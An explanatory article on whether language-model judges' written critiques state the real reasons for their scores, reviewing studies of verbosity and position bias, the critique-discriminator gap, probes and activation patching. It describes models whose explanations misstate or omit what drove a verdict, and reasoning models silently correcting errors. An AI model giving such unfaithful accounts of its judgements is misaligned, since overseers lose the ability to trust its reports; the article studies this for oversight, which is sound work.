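# Testing whether a language model's critiques state the real reasons for its judgements

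## What a self-critique is, and what would make it faithful

People now use large language models to grade text as well as to write it. A developer gives the model a piece of writing and a rubric, and the model returns a score, often with a few sentences of criticism that explain it. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", has spread to summaries, medical answers and short fiction, largely because human graders are slow and expensive. A reader can check the criticism, an engineer can search it for faults in the grading, and a model can use it to rewrite the text. But the criticism may not give the real reasons for the score, and it is hard to test whether it does.

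Studies of self-critique usually involve four objects. The draft, D, is the text being judged. The verdict, V, is the decision about D, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two texts. The critique, C, is the written explanation that comes with the verdict. The revision, R, is the text that a model writes after reading D and C. The model that produces V and C is the judge, and the model that produces R is the reviser. The same model is often both judge and reviser, and it may also have written D.

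Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to do all of these steps. In one example, a story about a quiet, hard-working king reveals only in its last words that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The draft summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The verdict is that the draft has a flaw, the critique is that it should mention the video game, and the revision puts the medieval kingdom inside Minecraft.

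### Two senses of "self"

"Self-critique" can mean a model's criticism of text it wrote or its explanation of a judgement it made. Saunders and colleagues worked mainly on the first kind. They required a critique to point out a legitimate shortcoming of the answer, which a person can check against the story without knowing anything about the model. The critique did not have to accompany a negative judgement, because on the critique task the researchers had the model write a criticism even when the answer was perfect. They separately collected its estimate of whether the answer had flaws.

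Faithfulness concerns the second relation, between C and V, and the question arises no matter who wrote D. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) isolated this relation by replacing models' explanations of their own yes-or-no decisions with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Language models acting as readers predicted a model's behaviour on similar cases slightly better from its own explanation than from a substitute, which suggests that a model explaining its own decision has some information that an outside model lacks.

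Much of the evidence about critiques comes from models explaining their verdicts on other systems' writing. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) had three open models grade summaries and stories that came mostly from other text generators. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied judges that compared a language model's summary with one from an older kind of program, which copies sentences out of the source. The findings probably carry over to a model that grades its own draft. However, earlier research reviewed by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) in *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that models tend to favour text they generated, so authorship can also affect a model's verdict on its own draft without appearing in the critique.

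### A running example

Suppose a model reads the report of a medical trial, writes a two-sentence summary, and grades the summary 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the critique "The summary omits the sample size." The critique is true, but the model gave the low score because the summary was short. It would have given the summary a 4 if it had been padded to a full paragraph without the sample size, and still a 2 if the sample size had been included without making it longer.

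The example is realistic in its choice of bias. Marioriyad and colleagues list verbosity bias, the tendency to give longer answers higher scores regardless of their quality, among the documented faults of model judges. The example is unrealistic in that we know the cause of the score, because we stipulated it. Nobody knows this about a real judge. A reviser who reads the critique will add the sample size, which will also make the summary longer. If the score then rises, the stated reason and the real one explain the rise equally well.

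### Faithful, plausible, correct and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that research on explanations had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A judge's critique is therefore faithful if it names the factors that produced the verdict. A critique can also be correct, meaning that what it says about the draft is true, and useful, meaning that it helps a reviser produce a better text.

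In variants of the invented case, the four can vary independently. Suppose the reader wanted a brief summary and has not seen the trial report.

| Critique | What lowered the score | Faithful | Plausible | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It omits the sample size." | Shortness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It is only two sentences long." | Shortness | Yes | No | Yes | No, it invites padding |
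| "It names the wrong drug." (The name is right.) | The judge misread the name | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "It misreports the dose." (The dose is right.) | Shortness | No | Yes | No | No |

The misread drug name, where the judge makes a mistake but explains it faithfully, is the easiest case to overlook. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen with model explanations in general. The opposite error, assuming that a true statement must be the judge's real reason, is probably more common. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) discusses this error in systems that cite documents, where a citation can support a sentence even though the model added it after writing the sentence.

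A panel of experts therefore cannot certify a critique as faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with an answer key, because a key records what a model ought to do. A clinician who confirms that the sample size is missing learns that the critique is correct, but not why the model gave the 2.

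Usefulness is no better as a guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use the system do better at their task because they soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust those with odd ones. Yet every highlight misrepresents what the system relied on.

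Herrewijnen and colleagues are stricter, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Whether that is right depends on how the person uses the explanation. Someone revising the draft needs the critique to be correct but not necessarily faithful, since they can safely add a missing sample size whatever produced the score. Terentowicz and colleagues also allow that unfaithful explanations can still help, for example in language learning. But a person who is changing the judge, or deciding how far to trust it, does need the critique to be faithful.

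A faithful critique must also leave out faults that did not affect the judgement. One that listed every conceivable fault would mention shortness, but it would not tell the reader which faults mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Probabilities Also Matter* about explanations that repeat the whole input, which include the factors that mattered but are uninformative because they include everything else too. Few critiques will be completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation to lose some information about the process behind a decision, and they propose degrees of faithfulness in place of a yes or no. If the missing sample size had counted slightly against the summary and its shortness had counted heavily, the invented critique would be partly faithful.

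Attempts to write the definition as mathematics run into trouble quickly. Tapwal and colleagues start from a condition which, in the letters above and with X for the features of the texts, reads:

Pr(V | X, C) = Pr(V | X)

In other words, once the features of the texts are known, the critique should carry no further information about the verdict. This condition can expose influences from outside the texts, such as a label that says who wrote a summary. It cannot expose the fault in the running example, because Tapwal and colleagues count length among the features in X. If those features determine the verdict, the equation holds whatever reason the critique gives, even if that reason is the font. Tapwal and colleagues do not try to verify the condition directly, because nobody can observe or control every feature in X. Instead, they test whether labels attached to the summaries change the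 verdict and the critique.

### Critiques written before the verdict and after it

Siegel and colleagues divide faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the explanation, so that editing or deleting parts of the explanation would change the decision.

The order in which the judge writes V and C limits which kind of faithfulness can apply. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the judge writes V first, C comes too late to influence it, so only explanatory faithfulness is in question. If the judge writes C first, C may be one of the causes of V. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, so a critique placed after the verdict may restate reasoning that came before it.

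Suppose the judge in the running example had written its critique before giving a score. Having written that the sample size is missing, it might well mark the summary down for that, and the omission would become a real cause of the 2. The summary's shortness could still affect the score, both by prompting the judge to look for something missing and by lowering the score directly. The critique would then have influenced the score but only partly explained it.

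In some graders, the score depends entirely on the critique. TIGERScore, which Terentowicz and colleagues discuss, lists the errors in a text, gives each a penalty and adds up the penalties to get the score. They count this as full faithfulness with respect to the final score, but with lower agreement with human graders. However, the reasons given for the penalties may still not be the real ones. A missing sample size, for example, could get a heavy penalty because the summary is short.

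Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the kinds separately. More capable models may solve many tasks without written reasoning, so there would be no reasoning on the page for the answer to depend on. A model might also come to use words in ways that people do not, so that its reasoning drives the answer but misleads a human reader. In a post about their study, Mayne and colleagues also expect explanations to play a smaller part over time in producing the answers they explain, and conclude that an explanation's accuracy matters whether or not it had any effect. In Siegel and colleagues' tests, writing the explanation before the answer did not reliably make it more accurate. With Llama 2 70B, the largest model they used, explaining first scored lower for faithfulness on two sets of questions and higher on a third.

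Two papers give some practical support for putting the verdict first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used judges' verdicts as rewards to train other models on medical and scientific questions. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker of two judges. They suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that the judge agreed more closely with human annotators when it gave its score before its explanation.

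Zhang and colleagues also had a stronger model check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. This doesn't show that the later critiques were more faithful, because a judge that has already given a score of 2 can write a critique that justifies a 2 without stating its real reasons for the score.

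### What depends on faithfulness, and why nobody can look up the answer

People who oversee AI systems hope to scan explanations for signs of things they would not approve of, such as racial bias or deception, as Siegel and colleagues describe. They will miss an objectionable factor if the explanation leaves it out. Marioriyad and colleagues found that the explanations of language-model judges often leave out labels that shifted their verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a court that reads a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, together with an explanation, and write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation there "may be the worst-case scenario".

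Unfaithful critiques cause less noticeable errors in debugging. An engineer who believed the critique in the running example might rewrite the rubric's line on sample sizes, and the judge would still penalise short summaries. Similar errors occur when verdicts and critiques become training data. If a team used the judge's scores as rewards and read its critiques to see what the rewards encouraged, it would expect better reporting of sample sizes but get longer summaries.

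None of these people can compare the critique with a record of the judge's reasons, because no readable record exists. A model learns its own strategies during training and carries them out through billions of computations for every word it writes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". Asking the model does not solve this. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that an explanation given after an answer comes from a further computation, which starts from the answer and need not involve whatever produced it. Given the trial report, the summary and the number 2, almost any capable model could notice that the sample size was missing.

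Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, but it does not read as a list of reasons. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, recorded the internal activity of two judges just before each scored a news summary. They fitted simple statistical models, called probes, to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of that activity. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did. On fluency, one judge's agreement with the experts was −0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a probe of the same judge reached 0.56. The judge evidently held information that its score did not convey. But published descriptions of the features in that judge refer to numbers and computer code, not to fluency or coherence. A successful probe also does not show whether the judge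 used the information.

Eftekharizadeh shows how easily that last step goes wrong. He or she planted a hint in a question and looked for its trace in the computation behind the model's later explanation. In one model, an edit along the direction that encoded the hint had a clear effect, but an edit along a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it. Methods that translate internal activity into sentences have the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description in which the model decides to soften bad news, and notes that such a description can be highly plausible but unfaithful.

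This leaves behaviour as the main evidence for something that nobody observes directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. One common assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that this assumption fits language models badly, since removing a comma can change the output. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) go further in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, arguing that tests based only on outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

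Siegel and colleagues accept that such tests don't reveal the mechanism, but think they still reveal something about the reasoning. If someone lengthens the summary, changes nothing else, and the score goes up, then this judge's verdict on this summary depends on length, whatever the underlying computation. We can then check whether the critique mentions length.

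## Recording the judgement that the critique should explain

Before testing a critique, a tester needs a record of the verdict that does not depend on the critique. In the running example, this record is the 2. Someone who had only the sentence about the missing sample size could guess that the judge rated the summary poorly, but they would be inferring the verdict from the critique that is supposed to explain it. The tester should therefore ask for V first, or in a separate run, and store it before reading C.

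A verdict recorded in a separate run may differ from the one the judge gives with its critique, because writing can change the verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges that reasoned in writing before scoring with judges that scored immediately. When the researchers averaged over the possible scores, the judges that scored immediately were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. If a judge gives a 3 without a critique and a 2 with one, the critique has to explain the 2, and the difference is worth recording too.

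### Sampled scores

The simplest record is a numerical score that the judge writes. Language models usually choose each piece of text at random from weighted possibilities, so the same judge can give the same draft different scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common score in 70 to 80 percent of runs, and the least consistent in 40 to 50 percent.

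*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 repeated trials with two small OpenAI models on 29 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated scorings of the same question accounted for the other 44.7 percent. These shares depend on the material, since a set with a few terrible answers would make the noise look smaller. They also depend on the judge. GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.77 and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.58 on a reliability measure where 1 means that repeated scores agree perfectly.

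Some grading is much steadier. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual answers given as lists, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same score in all five runs on 86 to 90 percent of 9,045 samples, and each tested model's average score moved by at most 0.0017. That variation is negligible for ranking models. But a critique explains one score on one draft, and the score changed at least once on 10 to 14 percent of the samples.

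The tester should therefore score each draft several times before altering anything. Suppose ten runs on the two-sentence summary give seven 2s and three 3s. If someone then lengthens the summary, a single 3 would not show that the change affected the score, but nine 4s in ten runs would be strong evidence that it did. The tester should also keep each critique with the score from the same run, because a critique that came with a 3 doesn't explain a 2. Repetition reveals only random variation, so it won't expose a bias that affects every run, such as a judge always penalising short summaries.

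Whole-number scores also miss small differences. Girrbach and colleagues compared the judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the response GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1 percent of pairs, but a higher or equal score in 92.6 percent. An edit could affect such a judge's assessment without changing its score.

It can be unclear which output is the verdict. During preliminary tests for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently gave a score that was inconsistent with its written reasoning, although Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The answer format can also change the judgement. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma 3 12B rated their similarity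 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A tester who records a yes or no and then asks for a critique of a score out of 5 may therefore record a different judgement from the one the critique explains.

### Probabilities in place of a single answer

With access to the probabilities behind the judge's next word, a tester can avoid some of this noise. Saunders and colleagues asked their model whether an answer contained flaws and, instead of sampling a reply, computed

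Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No))

from the model's raw output values, called logits. The result is a graded verdict, and it is the same every time for the same input. For a numerical scale, the equivalent is the expected score, which is each possible score multiplied by its probability and then added up.

Suppose a judge puts 95 percent of its probability on a 2 and 5 percent on a 1 for one summary. For another, it puts 50 percent on a 2, 45 percent on a 3 and 5 percent on a 4. The most likely score is 2 in both cases, but the expected scores are 1.95 and 2.55. Recording only the most likely score discards this difference, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of conflicts between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. The expected score also tends to be more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that it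 beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

The two kinds of probability have different weaknesses. Girrbach and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" worked well for choosing the better of two responses, but it was usually near 0 or 1, so it tracked graded human ratings poorly. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the prompts for either kind and produced nothing usable.

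When a judge reasons before scoring, the probabilities it assigns to each score reflect only the uncertainty left after one piece of reasoning. Once it has written that the sample size is missing and the summary deserves a 2, nearly all the probability at the next step will fall on 2, even if another run would have produced a 3. Measuring the full uncertainty therefore requires repeating the whole run, including the reasoning.

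### A choice between two drafts

Asking the judge which of two drafts is better makes it choose between drafts that it would give the same score, but the order of the drafts can influence its answer. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed and average the two answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this in *Opening LLM Judges* with 50 open models on eight sets of human preferences, and average accuracy rose from 0.577 to 0.625.

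Averaging over both orders lowered accuracy on one of the eight, LLMBar, from 0.483 to 0.456. LLMBar contains pairs in which the superficially better answer, often the longer one, is worse, and the judges' bias towards a position had been partly hiding their bias towards length. Removing noise or bias from the recorded judgements can therefore make the remaining bias easier to see, which is what someone testing a critique wants.

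A comparison also changes what the critique has to explain. If both summaries leave out the sample size, the omission is a real fault in each but cannot be the reason for preferring one. Critiques of single drafts should therefore be paired with scores of single drafts, and a critique that explains a preference should name a difference between the drafts.

### Probes, and whose judgement they record

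Researchers can fit a probe, a simple statistical model, to a judge's internal activity to predict whether a draft is good. On LLMBar, the judges' verdicts agreed with people 45.6 percent of the time, while Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes of the same judges reached 84.6 percent. Much of the probes' accuracy came from surface features, since always preferring the shorter answer would have scored 79.9 percent. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes fitted to shuffled labels.

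The probes' advantage depends on the task. When judges graded one answer at a time against a rubric, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did no better than the judges' scores, but Haldar and colleagues did find an advantage with single summaries. This may be partly because Haldar and colleagues fitted each probe to 1,280 summaries, while each of the two rubric tests had only 80 human scores. They also allowed the same news articles and summarising systems to appear in both the training and test data, so their probes could have learned to recognise a good system instead of a good summary.

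The main problem with using these probes to test critiques is that they are trained on people's ratings. They show what can be inferred about quality from the judge's activity, which may differ from what the judge decided. On fluency, for example, Haldar and colleagues' probe agreed with the experts and the judge did not. The rubric required text without formatting problems, and every summary in the collection was in lower case. The judge may have marked summaries down for this, and so may the untrained human raters, who also disagreed with the experts. If so, a faithful critique would mention the missing capitals, but it would look wrong when checked against the probe.

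*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that a probe of this kind needs access to the judge's internal activity and a set of labelled verdicts, and may need refitting whenever developers retrain the judge. Probes are better suited to finding knowledge that the verdict leaves out than to recording the verdict.

### The gap between discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues used a recorded judgement to test whether a model can state in a critique everything it can tell about an answer. They compared how well the model could generate answers, tell good answers from flawed ones, and write critiques. They trained the same model on all three tasks, so that any mistake it could recognise in one should in principle be recognisable in the others.

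The difficulty is that the three outputs are an answer, a probability and a sentence, which have no common unit. Saunders and colleagues turned each into a way of picking answers, and then measured how good the picked answers were:

- **Generator (G).** Take one answer from the model, with no selection.
- **Discriminator (D).** Take two answers to the same question and keep the one that the model considers less likely to be flawed, going by its probability of "yes".
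- **Critique (C).** Take two answers, have the model write a critique of each, and have a person rate whether each critique is valid and how severe a flaw it identifies. Keep the answer with the less severe critique.

The researchers' name for the difference between the last two is the critique-discriminator gap, or CD gap:

CD gap = quality of answers picked by D − quality of answers picked by C

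Similarly, the GD gap is D minus G, and the GC gap is C minus G. A positive CD gap means the model's yes-or-no judgement picks better answers than its critiques do.

Having the discriminator choose between two answers to the same question has two advantages over measuring its plain accuracy. First, plain accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad answers, which changes with the model because larger models make fewer mistakes. Second, a discriminator could raise its plain accuracy by recognising which questions are hard, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

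Quality can mean a rating from 1 to 7, the share of answers without flaws, or the rate at which picked answers beat the model's ordinary ones. On this last measure, G is 0.5 by definition. If the ordinary answer is one of the N candidates, the ceiling for D and C is 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.75 for two candidates. With two, a perfect picker chooses the ordinary answer half the time, which counts as half a win, and a better one the other half, which counts as a full win. If D's picks won 62 percent of comparisons and C's won 57 percent, the CD gap would be 5 percentage points.

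The researchers ran the comparison on summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, using human judgements as the standard of quality, and on artificial tasks where a program could check everything.

| Task | What a valid critique must name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A real shortcoming of the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT: make every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that is still false | Positive |
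| Addition of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and the right answer | Negative |
| Alphabetize: sort a list of words | A missing or extra word, or a misplaced pair | Negative |

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all, so both kinds of selection usually helped. Across five models of increasing capability, the CD gap stayed roughly constant on summaries. On most of the artificial tasks, it may have shrunk as models improved. On RACE, where critiques already scored close to the best possible, the trend was the opposite. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that larger models may still have knowledge of flaws that they do not state.

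### What the gap leaves open

C has help that D lacks, because a person or a program checks every critique. The model can propose a flaw it has little confidence in, and the checker will discard it if it is wrong. The negative gaps therefore do not show that models can explain more than they know. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this help produced the gaps. A fairer comparison would have the model rate its own critiques. They expected D to score higher than C on those tasks under that comparison, but did not test this.

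With summaries, showing the human checker eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing one, but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. In a related test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Its ratings of its own best critiques became more useful as it wrote more critiques, but levelled off below its direct yes-or-no judgement. So asking for too few critiques probably doesn't fully explain the gap on summaries.

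A positive gap can arise even if the model isn't withholding flaws it has detected. Different people wrote the summaries in the training data, and some made more mistakes than others. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might use a writer's style to predict that a summary is flawed without detecting any particular flaw. "This reads like the work of someone careless" would then be a faithful explanation of the verdict, but the human checker would reject it because it names no flaw in the summary. The C arm rewards correct critiques, so a model that gave its real reasons could widen the gap.

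The human standard was also weak. Labellers found something to criticise in 54 percent of the model's summaries without help, and in 78 percent when they saw the model's critiques. If people systematically miss certain flaws, catching those flaws does not raise D or C.

Even if measured perfectly, the CD gap would show what critiques leave out but reveal little about whether the reasons they give are false. A model might detect three flaws, base its verdict on all of them and mention only one. Its critique would be incomplete but sincere, and D would exceed C. Conversely, suppose the judge in the running example always marks down the shorter summary and always blames a missing sample size. If shorter summaries usually do lack the sample size, its verdicts and critiques will pick the same drafts, so the gap will be zero even though every critique is unfaithful.

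The model learned to write critiques by imitating criticisms that people had written, and was not trained to explain its own judgement. The researchers separately tested whether the critiques helped the model revise its answers, but that test does not show whether the critiques match its judgement. A positive gap does not require privileged self-knowledge, since another model might pick the better answer just as well.

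These measurements come from 2022 models, and nobody seems to have published the same three-way comparison for current ones. Later research has focused on the gap between generating and checking. *RankAlign* (2025), for example, measures how closely a model's tendency to produce an answer correlates with its tendency to approve it when asked, across a range of possible answers. It uses the full range of probabilities instead of a choice between two answers, but it doesn't involve critiques.

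### Errors that reasoning models correct without mentioning

Models that write out their reasoning provide a newer example of unstated knowledge. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four open models and let the models continue. In one case, the reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

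On altered school-level mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected an inserted mistake in 55 to 78 percent of cases, reaching the right answer after wrong reasoning. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3 4B corrected it openly in 42.7 percent of cases and silently in 20.1 percent. When the researchers inserted no mistake, the highest rate of silent correction was 1.9 percent. Silent correction may therefore be largely a response to errors that the model would not have made itself.

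The researchers then compared the models' internal activity when they wrote correct answers after sound reasoning and after corrupted reasoning. They called the average difference, which is a direction in the model's activity, the critique vector. Adding this vector while a model worked, a technique called steering, increased detection of errors in step-by-step mathematics solutions by about 5 percent on one benchmark. On the altered school-level problems, adding it raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent.

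Steering therefore shows that this direction influences how well the models catch mistakes. It is less certain that the models had noticed the inserted mistake each time they silently corrected it. The effect persisted when the researchers hid the original question, and on new problems that the models could not have memorised. But the correct 3 and 4 were still in the reasoning, so a model could have redone the sum without noticing the mistake. Phan and colleagues also compared final answers with the reasoning before them, rather than asking for a critique of a draft. Their result shows that a judgement can go unstated, but not that a model gives a false account of one.

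### Tracing a verdict through a judge

Two studies from September 2026 intervened inside judges themselves. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied Themis and Prometheus, two models of 8 and 7 billion parameters that their developers trained to grade text. The researchers started with news summaries and had GPT-4o insert one error into each, such as a wrong name, a changed number or a misspelling. They then ran the judge on the flawed summary while replacing its activity at one point with the activity recorded from the clean version. This is called activation patching, and its effect is

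(patched score − flawed score) / (clean score − flawed score)

If the clean summary gets a 4, the flawed one a 2 and the patched run a 3, the patch has restored half of the lost score, so the effect is 0.5.

Both judges have 32 layers, which process the text one after another. Early layers registered the error at the altered word. In Themis, 30 percent of the components whose removal changed the rating were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times the share expected by chance. Layers 13 to 15 carried the information to the position where the score would appear. The rating became readable around layer 26 in Themis and 25 in Prometheus. A planted error can therefore lower these judges' scores through a traceable route.

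The study covers only errors that the judges responded to. Vasava and Jiang discarded pairs in which the expected score moved by less than 0.05, which left 25 to 40 percent of the pairs with language errors and 50 to 70 percent of those with factual errors. The design also could not reveal a bias towards length, since every pair differed by one deliberate mistake. They prompted both judges to write only a number, so there was no critique to compare with the traces.

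Mukherjee and Sitaram looked directly for the biases in 41 judges that compared pairs of answers. Disabling a few components reduced the effect of position by 33 to 54 percent, while disabling random ones reduced it by about 3 percent. They also found a direction that represented length. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, so length had been affecting those verdicts. However, agreement with human preferences did not improve, which suggests that removing a bias does not by itself give a judge better reasons.

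They claim to have shown that information is present in a judge's activity and that intervening there can change the verdict. Both can be true even if the judge didn't use that information to reach its original verdict, and they leave open whether it did.

In five open models, Feldhus and colleagues found a set of components that contributed to both ratings and yes-or-no answers, followed by separate components for each format. Disabling the shared set ruined the models' judgements. In four of the five, it damaged factual knowledge no more than disabling the same number of random components did, but the loss could still be large, as when Qwen2.5 7B's score on one set of clinical questions fell from 78 to 48 percent. This supports the earlier advice to keep the answer format fixed, because the same underlying assessment can lead to different verdicts in different formats.

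None of these studies compared a judge's activity with its written critique, though existing methods would be enough to do so. A researcher could record the judge's score of 2 and its complaint about the sample size, remove the direction that represents length, and run the judge again on the same summary. If the score rose to 4, length had probably lowered the first score, and the critique had failed to mention it. The researcher would still have to check that the edit removed only length, because a direction found by comparing long and short texts may also represent how complete they are.

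## Having a second model grade the critique

The easiest way to test a critique is to have a second model, the critique grader, read and rate it. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the practice, calls this model a "meta-judge". The tester doesn't need to rerun the judge or look inside it, and a grader is faster than people. But the grader has access only to text, which limits what its ratings can show.

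### Setting up the grader

In the running example, the tester could show the grader the trial report, the two-sentence summary, the rubric, the score of 2 and the critique, "The summary omits the sample size." The grader needs the report, the summary and the critique to check whether the critique is true, but only the score, the scale and the critique to check whether the critique fits the score. Showing it more for the second check may lead it to score the summary again.

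In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o compare models' explanations of code reviews with the verdicts. They told it not to consider whether the code was correct. GPT-4o labelled each explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, with a confidence score and a short piece of evidence for a person to inspect.

The rating scale matters too. In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) had people rate critiques from 0 (bad) to 3 (very good), with no middle value, so that raters had to decide whether each critique was acceptable. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a scale from 1 to 10, gave the grader a reference critique that people had corrected, and told it to treat the reference as an 8.

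The tester then has people grade a sample of the same critiques and compares their grades with the model's. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in what users give them, three annotators labelled 180 samples that a panel of three models had also graded. The panel agreed with the annotators 78 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is worth reporting because if people approved 90 percent of the critiques, a grader that approved everything would agree with them 90 percent of the time.

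Human labels can also be incomplete. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators marked judges' criticisms of AI agents' work as "Spot On", "Poor Reasoning" or "Should Not Have Flagged". They labelled only the errors that a judge raised, so the labels don't show which errors it missed.

### Four questions that a single grade can merge

A grader asked whether a critique is "good" may be answering any of four questions.

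| Question | What the grader needs | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the critique true of the text? | The trial report and the summary | Yes, the sample size is missing |
| Does it agree with the verdict? | The score, the scale and the critique | Yes, a missing fact fits a 2 |
| Is it specific enough to act on? | The critique and the summary | Yes, the writer can add the number |
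| Is it the reason for the verdict? | Evidence of how the judge reached its score | No, the judge penalised shortness |

A grader that sees only the report, the summary, the score and the critique can't tell whether the critique gives the real reason for the score. Suppose two judges give the same summary a 2, and both write that it leaves out the sample size. One lowered the score because of the omission, and the other because the summary was short. Only the first judge's critique is faithful, but the grader's input is identical in both cases, so it has no basis for rating them differently. Even a more capable grader would need further evidence, such as each judge's score for a longer summary that also left out the sample size.

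The grader will still give a faithfulness score if the tester asks for one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a blog post about a small test, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B rate four models' explanations on nine criteria, including faithfulness. Average faithfulness scores ranged from 4.38 to 4.51 out of 5. These scores may reflect how well the explanations fit the texts, but readers cannot tell from them what produced the models' answers. Gu and colleagues are more careful and state in a footnote that they make no claims about how language models reason internally.

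Specificity also needs a definition. The grading prompt in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, separates explicit advice, where authors can see directly what to change, from implicit advice, where they have to infer it. By that definition, the critique in the running example is implicit because it names something missing without telling the writer to add it. An explicit version would be "State the number of patients."

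### Explanations that agree with wrong verdicts

Jin and Chen tested five models as code reviewers on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge, without running it, whether each program met its written requirements. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, some also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a corrected program as well.

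GPT-4o found few inconsistent explanations when it graded its own reviews. Across all three sets of tasks, it labelled 24 explanations contradictory or unclear under the second prompt and 39 under the fullest one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the corresponding counts were 185 and 128. In 93 percent of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected the code but wrote an explanation that approved of it, while in 88 percent of Gemini's, it accepted the code but described faults. An engineer could use this pattern to decide which verdicts to check by hand.

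A reviewer could produce few contradictions and still judge programs badly. On the largest set, GPT-4o rejected 35.9 percent of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 87.9 percent (451 programs) under the fullest prompt. The grader labelled only 17 of GPT-4o's explanations on that set inconsistent, so more than 400 must have supported a wrong rejection. Across all five reviewers, nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. Another 14 percent relied on requirements that the task did not contain.

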